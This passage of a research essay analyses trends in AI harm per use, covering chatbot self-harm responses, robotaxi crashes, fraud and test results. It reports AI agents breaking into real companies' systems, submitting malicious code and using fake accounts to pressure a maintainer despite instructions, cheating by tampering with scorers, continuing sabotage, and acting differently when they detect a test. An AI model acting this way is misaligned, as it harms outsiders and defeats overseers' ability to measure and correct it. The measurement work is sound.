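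| ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic | About 75%, falling to 60% | Web visits may not reflect use through phone apps |
| Weekly users who show suicidal intent | 0.15% | OpenAI published one estimate, in October 2025, for its own users |
| Undesired responses | 60% to July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI measured these on difficult test conversations |

Errors in the first four rows affect the totals much more than the rate. If the true share of users showing suicidal intent were 0.3 per cent in both years, conversations and undesired responses would both double, and the rate would still fall from 60 to 33 per cent. The fall comes almost entirely from the last row. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying use by OpenAI's response rates, so they did not find the fall by comparing separate counts of harm and use.

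### How far to trust OpenAI's response rates

OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". In its later account of GPT-5.1, OpenAI says such tests are closer to a "worst case" and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The true number of undesired responses in 2025 was therefore probably well below 4 million. OpenAI may also count replies as "undesired" when they fall short of its guidelines without encouraging self-harm.

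The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerate the failure rate by the same factor for every model. The change from August to October 2025 gives some support for this. The estimated rate of undesired responses fell from 20 to 8 per cent, a 60 per cent reduction, and OpenAI estimated a 65 per cent reduction in real conversations after it updated the August model. But on two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures fell by a little under half, from 12.6 to 6.7 per cent and from 19.5 to 11 per cent.

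The comparison with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's earlier model, is less certain. In the estimate, undesired responses fall from 60 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 87 per cent. But when clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found a reduction of only 52 per cent. With that reduction, the rate would still fall from 60 per cent, but only to 29 per cent in the last three months of 2025, and the average for the year would be above 40 per cent. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the responses they rated.

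All these figures come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing improvement, and Mengesha and colleagues assume they apply to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking, so this assumption covered more people each year. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60 per cent, the overall rate would have fallen to about 42 per cent rather than 33 per cent.

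An average can also hide rising risk in one group. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps designed to agree with them. Character.AI, the largest of these apps, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, and a safer version of ChatGPT would not have protected those users.

### What the estimate implies

The yearly totals don't show that the weekly number of undesired responses rose and then fell during 2025. The same inputs give about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and, if use grew steadily, nearly 150,000 a week by July 2025. The assumed rate of undesired responses was constant over those 19 months, so more use explains the whole increase. By December there were far more users, but the rate was only 8 per cent, and the weekly number had fallen to about 29,000. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot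 detect a rise and fall within one period.

They expressed their uncertainty by assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then repeatedly drew random values around these estimates and classified each result. Their final weights were 58.6 per cent for "mitigating", 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

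Under these assumptions, harm per use falls in about 82 per cent of the draws and rises in about 14 per cent. To get the middle figure, the method subtracts the second share from the first and counts only the difference, about 68 per cent, towards a definite trajectory. It labels the remainder "unclassifiable" as a penalty for conflicting results. The weights are no more reliable than the two error factors, which the researchers describe as rough estimates.

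The incident databases provide a weak check. Individual cases in both databases rose threefold, matching the rise in exposure, so the cases alone would suggest that harm per use had not changed. If reporters had become more likely to cover such cases, harm per use must have fallen, as estimated. But there are so few cases that one or two more in 2024 would have changed the result.

### Self-driving cars and collisions per mile

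Miles are a better measure of exposure than conversations, because a company can record them directly. Abraham and colleagues used the mileage that companies must report to California to adjust the AIID's count of self-driving incidents from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was essentially flat, with a slope of −0.007 incidents a month. The adjusted rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period.

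That decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27 per cent of the time. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the growth of the fleets, rather than rising danger, drives the number of incidents. But the count did not rise in these years, so there was no increase for larger fleets to explain. The incident data also came from news reports, and the AIID's monthly counts were barely correlated with California's collision reports. The rate could have fallen because journalists lost interest in minor crashes.

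Mengesha and colleagues avoided the news by using crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Factor of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | 0.58 |

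They gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent. Their crash counts are much more reliable than the AIID's, although one crash can produce several reports. The mileage is less certain. For 2024 they used figures from an industry association. For 2025 they divided the total miles announced by Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, by its estimated share of all self-driving miles.

That share was the average of 49 and 68 per cent. The 68 per cent figure was Waymo's share of crash reports, which would equal its share of miles only if its cars crashed as often as everyone else's. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49 per cent, and about 7.5 using 68 per cent. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell whichever share is used.

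Newer work gives a similar rate but not an independent one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes in federal reports for four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Its central estimate of 116 million miles gives 5.6 crashes per million miles, but that mileage also comes from Waymo's announcements. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares self-driving crashes with those of human drivers using only public federal data, but both of its sources are crash records, which do not include the total miles that self-driving fleets cover. Operators still supply the mileage for these estimates, and they also file the crash reports.

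The four cities also show how an average crash rate can fall without any car becoming safer. The estimated rate was about 3 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7 in San Francisco. If a company moved half its San Francisco fleet to Phoenix, its overall rate would drop. These figures are rough because the paper divided the miles among the cities according to where Waymo had driven in the past.

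Total crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but some of the new robotaxi trips replaced trips by human drivers, who would also have crashed sometimes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full account would subtract the crashes those human drivers would have had, so a rise in crashes involving AI does not necessarily mean more crashes on the road.

### An insurance index for generative AI

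Insurers want a measure like deaths per mile for AI as a whole to help them decide what to charge. Trout and colleagues tried to build one for chatbots and other recent generative systems. They scaled each data series to equal 1 in 2023, averaged the incident series and the usage series separately, and divided the incident average by the usage average.

The incident index combines four series: relevant AIID incidents, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access. Trout and colleagues counted business spending twice because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

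By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6 per cent of its 2023 level. Leaving out any one series gave a figure between 11.2 and 30.9 per cent. Of the 45 ratios calculated after removing one or two series, 44 fell. The exception used only company disclosures to measure incidents, and those had very little data for 2023.

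These checks show that no single series produced the decline, but they cannot correct a bias that several series share. For example, Trout and colleagues suspect that press coverage is shrinking, which would lower the ratio even if AI had not become safer. Reduced coverage could explain the whole decline only if an incident's chance of being recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems unlikely because editors have become much better at finding incidents, but a smaller drop could explain part of the decline.

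Better detection and the inclusion of prevented harm bias the ratio in the opposite direction. Both inflate the companies' disclosures, so the ratio falls too little. The usage index grows faster than the number of occasions on which AI could hurt someone, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google's figures include the AI it runs on ordinary searches.

The most consistent comparison uses only OpenAI's figures. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 per cent. Better detection may hide a larger improvement, but the measured fall is far smaller than 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues call the index descriptive because it has only three yearly data points and mixes harms with near misses, lawsuits and blocked misuse.

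They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Their 2022 example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If incidents per use fell by 80 per cent while the average loss per incident grew sixfold, the loss per use would rise by 20 per cent (0.2 × 6 = 1.2).

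### When nobody can count the attempts

Researchers sometimes lack a denominator even for accidental harm. Nobody keeps a full count of facial recognition searches by American state and local police, for example, so Mengesha and colleagues could not say whether wrongful arrests had become more common per search. Police forces could be required to count their searches, but criminals will not report how many people they tried to defraud, and failed attempts often leave no record.

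In reports on cyberattacks compiled by the telecommunications company Verizon, about 87 per cent of the security incidents recorded at large financial firms in one year were confirmed data breaches, and 96 per cent the next. Attackers almost certainly do not succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues think firms deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators mainly after a breach. The missing failed attacks are like Penrose's complementary pairs, because in both cases the way data are collected leaves out cases needed for a fair comparison.

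The researchers classed even the trend in the number of breaches as "unclassifiable". The number fell from 117 to 50 at large financial firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector, and most of the breaches were at firms of unknown size.

They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. Americans filed about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud with the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. According to older surveys, 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer body. A rise in that share to 7.3 per cent would explain the whole increase in complaints.

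The number of Americans online barely changes, so dividing the number of victims by it would give a rate that follows the complaints. Dividing by the number of attempted scams would show how often a scam succeeds. Security companies report steep rises in attempts, including a 1,300 per cent increase in deepfake fraud attempts on call centres from 2024 to 2025. Mengesha and colleagues think the number of attempts is probably growing faster than the number of victims, which might mean that people are learning to recognise the scams.

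It might also mean that scams have become easier to attempt. If a fraudster uses AI to send ten times as many messages and finds twice as many victims, the success rate falls by 80 per cent but the number of victims still doubles. More driving can justify some additional crashes because it gets people where they need to go, but more attempted fraud brings the public no benefit. AI's ability to multiply those attempts is part of the danger.

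Dividing misuse by all AI use is even more misleading. If millions of office workers start using chatbots to write emails, the number of deepfake scams per user will fall even if fraudsters are as active as before. The insurance index has this weakness because its incidents include scams and banned accounts, while its usage figures come mostly from ordinary customers.

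## Applying the genetic tests to AI incident counts

To test claims of anticipation, geneticists excluded suspect cases, looked for missing ones, set up controls, counted healthy relatives and finally measured DNA. Each step has a rough counterpart for AI incidents, and researchers already have some of the data needed.

The comparison with genetics is only an analogy. People who study AI incidents have mostly borrowed from public-health surveillance, which also relies on late and incomplete reports. Abraham and colleagues took three practices from it: correcting for reporting delays, dividing by exposure, and assigning each hazard to a phase such as "rapid expansion". Governments used similar phases during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to act on poor case counts. Mengesha and colleagues adapted a checklist that doctors use to frame clinical questions, so that an analyst must state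 who or what is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which event counts as harm, and over what period.

The problem with AI counts is closer to the one geneticists faced than to that of tracking an epidemic. Geneticists disagreed about whether there was a trend at all, while health officials tracking an epidemic usually know that the disease is real and want to know how far it has spread.

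### Removing the cases that prompted the search

Höweler left out every pair that included an index patient, and anticipation remained in nearly all the others.

For AI, the index case is the event that prompts a search. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. In August it found transcripts that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, so excluding the cases that prompted it leaves none of that severity.

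That is good evidence against there being many undetected break-ins of this kind at Anthropic. It would be stronger if an outsider had done the search. Anthropic examined its own records and relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience that month. An alert led its staff to a test run in which an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped the tests, reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of them. Excluding the run that triggered the alert, nine of 121 runs contained such behaviour, so the first case was not isolated.

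Index cases are harder to remove from the AI Incident Database, because its public records do not show what led an editor to each event. The six older incidents that Atherton found in Kosovo raised the total for 2025, so leaving out only the election videos that prompted his search would not be enough. Höweler tried to examine every relative in a family, whereas Atherton did not search every other small country as thoroughly as Kosovo. Leaving out the whole Kosovo cluster would be fairer, and would lower the total for 2025 from at least 399 to at least 393.

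The six records from the Kosovo search make little difference, but other searches also added to the database. If editors labelled each record as an unprompted submission, a keyword alert or a deliberate search, anyone could calculate the growth in unprompted submissions alone. The editors' own projects wouldn't affect that figure, though public interest in AI still would.

### Comparing patchy counts with fuller ones

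A trend that comes from patchy records should weaken as the records become more complete. In inherited prion disease, the gap in age of onset between generations shrank as Minikel and colleagues recovered missing cases, but in myotonic dystrophy, careful searches did not find the parent-child pairs that patchy records would have left out.

For AI incidents, a researcher can compare the growth of a news-based count with that of a mandatory reporting series for the same kind of harm. Suppose the law requires companies to report every injury that a delivery robot causes. Over several years, the mandatory reports rise from 1,000 to 2,000, while a news-based database's count of the same injuries rises from 100 to 400. If the law covers the same events throughout and companies comply equally well, the number of injuries has doubled. The change in media reporting is then:

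**change in media reporting = change in media count ÷ change in injuries = 4 ÷ 2 = 2**

The database's share of reported injuries rose from one in ten to one in five. The remaining doubling in its count is the change in miles travelled multiplied by the change in harm per mile, and the mandatory reports do not show how much each changed. Harm per mile stayed the same if the robots travelled twice as far, and halved if they travelled four times as far.

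This calculation works if companies report a steady share of injuries, even if they don't report all of them. The next table shows how the answer changes if compliance or the law's scope shifts while the news database keeps the same rules. The numbers are factors of change.

| What happened to the mandatory reports | Injuries | Media reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Same scope, steady compliance | 2 | 2 |
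| Compliance rose from 50 to 75 per cent | 1.33 | 3 |
| Compliance fell from 75 to 50 per cent | 3 | 1.33 |
| Half the later reports were of a kind the law had not covered before | 1 | 4 |

Real data do not yet allow such a clean calculation. Abraham and colleagues compared month-to-month changes, rather than overall growth, in the AIID's self-driving incidents and California's mandatory collision reports. The AIID also had too few of these incidents to give a reliable growth rate.

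National crash reports are more promising for this calculation. Their number rose by a factor of 1.9 from 2024 to 2025, so the only figure still needed is a count of the AIID's self-driving incidents in those two years, restricted to the same vehicles and kinds of crash. The researcher would have to allow for the batch of self-driving incidents that the editors deliberately collected in the summer of 2026.

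No public series of mandatory reports covers deepfakes, fraud or chatbot conversations. For these harms, researchers could use the merged list of 9,001 incidents from three databases and check whether growth slows as they add each source. This test is weaker because all three databases depend heavily on the news, so combining them will not recover any chatbot failures that newspapers did not report in 2021.

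The search must also be equally thorough for every year, which Atherton's work in Kosovo may not have been. An editor could keep the effort constant by searching the same newspapers for the same two months of each year and spending the same number of hours on each year, although some older articles will have disappeared from the web.

### Using an unchanged technology as a control

Critics of anticipation used negative controls, such as violent deaths and sporadic prion disease, to show that the way cases were collected could create the pattern by itself.

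A control for AI incidents could use news reports on an older technology that has hardly changed, such as passenger lifts. An editor would search the same newspapers in the same languages for lift accidents in 2024 and 2025, and require the same standard of evidence. Safety inspectors' figures would show whether the true number of accidents had changed. If those figures stayed flat while the news count rose by 20 per cent, the search would have become 20 per cent better at finding accidents, perhaps because more local newspapers were online or translation software had improved. Dividing the AIID's growth factor of 1.55 by 1.2 would then leave a factor of 1.29 for other causes.

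Counting lift accidents would probably understate the change in reporting, because a reporter who becomes interested in AI and starts looking for chatbot failures has no reason to look for lift accidents too. Speed cameras that fine the wrong driver might be a better control. In 2015 a journalist would probably have called such a case a computer error, but today some would call it an AI failure. A count of these stories could detect both the new interest and the new label. However, the control requires technology that has not changed, and some manufacturers may have added AI to their cameras.

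Even a good control would correct the counts only roughly, because lift accidents and AI incidents reach the news in different ways. The control deaths in prion families had the same weakness.

I know of no such control for the AIID. Abraham and colleagues used Google searches to adjust their deepfake figures but not their self-driving car figures, because they assumed that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash are short and do not bias the record. Comparing news reports of ordinary taxi crashes in San Francisco with the separate police records of those crashes would help test that assumption.

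### Counting the uses that caused no harm

Including healthy carriers of the prion mutation shrank the false gap between generations. The AI counterpart of a healthy carrier is a use that ended without harm, so counting such uses measures exposure. Where researchers have tried this, harm per use seems to have fallen for self-driving cars and, much less certainly, for conversations about self-harm.

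Unusually, AISI's review of its 122 runs included the uneventful ones. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of those 43, or 21 per cent. That leaves one such run among the 79 with other models, or about 1 per cent. A database entry for the incident would show neither rate. The 21 per cent does not apply to ordinary customers' use, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

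The choice of denominator can greatly change the incident rate. Anthropic's four break-ins among 481 million transcripts come to one in 120 million. But many of those transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking, which gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything. The first scan covered only tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The rate there was three in 141,000, or one in 47,000, which is about 2,500 times the rate across all 481 million transcripts.

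Höweler avoided this problem by comparing his patients with relatives who had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation, rather than with everyone in Rotterdam. Mengesha and colleagues' checklist similarly requires the analyst to define the opportunity for harm before counting anything.

Measuring a trend also requires counts from earlier periods. AI companies that keep transcripts could draw a random sample of agent runs from each quarter and ask reviewers to grade them without knowing the dates, which would stop reviewers from applying stricter standards to recent runs. If they found no serious case among 30,000 runs, the true rate would probably be below one in 10,000. Break-ins may be rarer than that, so this method would work better for more common faults, such as ignoring an instruction.

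### Standard tests as a counterpart to repeat length

The nearest AI counterpart to repeat length is the result of a standard test that researchers run on one model after another. That result does not depend on whether a victim complains or a newspaper reports the incident. Researchers can also test an old model today if its developer still makes it available, much as a laboratory can test a stored blood sample.

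AISI developed such a test from its July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The researchers first replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They gave Mythos 5 the summary of earlier work it had been using and started it from the point just before it submitted the code. They also added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When asked separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers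 then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. A questionnaire would have been a poor marker because the model's answers did not match its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a hacking exercise with a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. The models from each company are in approximate order of release:

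| Developer | Model | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate fell sharply in Claude models after Mythos 5 and rose in successive OpenAI models. Mythos 5 is the index case, because the researchers modelled the scenarios on what it had done. A test built around one model's failure is likely to produce a high rate for that model. Without Mythos 5, Anthropic's figures fall steadily from 8 per cent to 0. The 8 per cent figure, for Opus 4.8, may be too low because that model often ran out of working memory before finishing.

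A score of 0 can also have different causes. When the models did not attack, GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score may therefore reflect limited skill more than restraint, which would help explain why the more capable OpenAI models scored worse.

### When a model recognises the test

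A model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas measuring a DNA repeat does not change its length. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 per cent of runs that its conduct might be under test. The newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these newer models attacked less because Anthropic had trained them better or because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

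Anthropic has published a related measure from its own behavioural audits. It uses a model's internal activity to estimate how often awareness of testing shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the results as 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour.

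If Opus 5.5 recognised AISI's test in 36 per cent of runs and never attacked in those, but attacked at Mythos 5's rate of 60 per cent in the rest, its overall rate would be 0.64 × 60, or about 38 per cent. The observed rate was 0, so awareness at that level could explain only part of the fall. But Anthropic's audits used different situations, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised AISI's scenarios far more often. Awareness could explain the whole fall only if the model recognised practically all of them.

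A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. If it concluded that no real person could be harmed, it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. Its 32 per cent score is still a concern because its instructions ruled out the attack, and because Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer as simulated in the original incident.

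### One marker for many kinds of harm

Other standard tests do not show the same trends. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from AISI's study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, such as looking up an answer online or attacking a system outside the task. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But on the scenarios based on the July incident, the rate rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

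In another test, researchers gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. AISI found that Opus 4.6 did so in 3 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 7 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. Myotonic dystrophy type 1 has a single mutation to measure, but this test covers only one kind of AI misbehaviour, and a model that seldom sabotages research may still cheat or give dangerous advice.

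The security company Gray Swan launched a broader tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026, with 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

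These results cover a single point in time, so they compare models rather than years. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, but Flash and Neon may be different product lines rather than successive versions of one model. Gray Swan plans to test each new release. If it keeps the scenarios the same and also tests older models, the tracker could provide comparable results over time, which the incident databases cannot.

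Researchers would still have to show that models with worse scores in such a series cause more harm per use once people adopt them, just as longer repeats are linked to earlier onset. Mythos 5 did badly both in AISI's original runs and in the later scenarios, but the scenarios came from those runs, so the agreement is weak evidence. A better study would record each model's scores before release and compare them with its later incidents per million tasks. To estimate total harm, researchers would also need to know how much people used each model.

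### Where the analogy fails

Geneticists compared ages of onset in pairs of relatives, whereas AI databases count incidents, which don't come in pairs. The closest equivalent is the same product before and after an update. Missing cases also affect averages and counts differently. Losing half the patients at random leaves their average age of onset about the same, but losing half the incidents at random halves the total. The growth rate is then right only if the database misses the same share of incidents every year.

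Delay also distorts the two kinds of data in opposite directions. In the prion families, children who would fall ill late were missing from the data, which created a false trend toward earlier onset. In an AI database, the most recent incidents are missing, so the latest total is too low and growth looks slower than it is. Slow reporting therefore cannot have caused the rise in recorded incidents, although better reporting could have.

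The delay varies by type of harm. Abraham and colleagues found a mean of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. A few very late reports can greatly raise a mean without moving the median, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a count made in January would probably miss a larger share of the previous autumn's self-driving incidents than of its deepfakes.

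Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with a method called nowcasting. If 60 per cent of a month's incidents have normally been reported by now, and the database holds 30 for that month, the estimate is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The correction assumes that reports arrive at the usual speed, an assumption that fails when an editor clears a backlog or searches old newspapers.

A simpler remedy is to count each year's incidents the same length of time after that year ended, as the AI Index may have done for 2024 and 2025. Anyone could do this for earlier years using the two dates on each AIID record. This would remove most of the effect of delay, but not the effect of editors becoming faster.

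The growth in AI use has no parallel in the family studies either. A child's chance of inheriting myotonic dystrophy is the same as in Fleischer's day, while the number of people using ChatGPT grew sixfold in two years. Definitions have also shifted more for AI incidents. Psychiatrists could apply one definition of onset to both generations, but the AIID keeps expanding its rules, and a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes.

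Finally, publishing an AI incident can affect later harm, whereas publishing a family tree did not alter anyone's DNA. The report can prompt a company to repair the fault, or show criminals a method that works. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model on published questions. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private for that reason.
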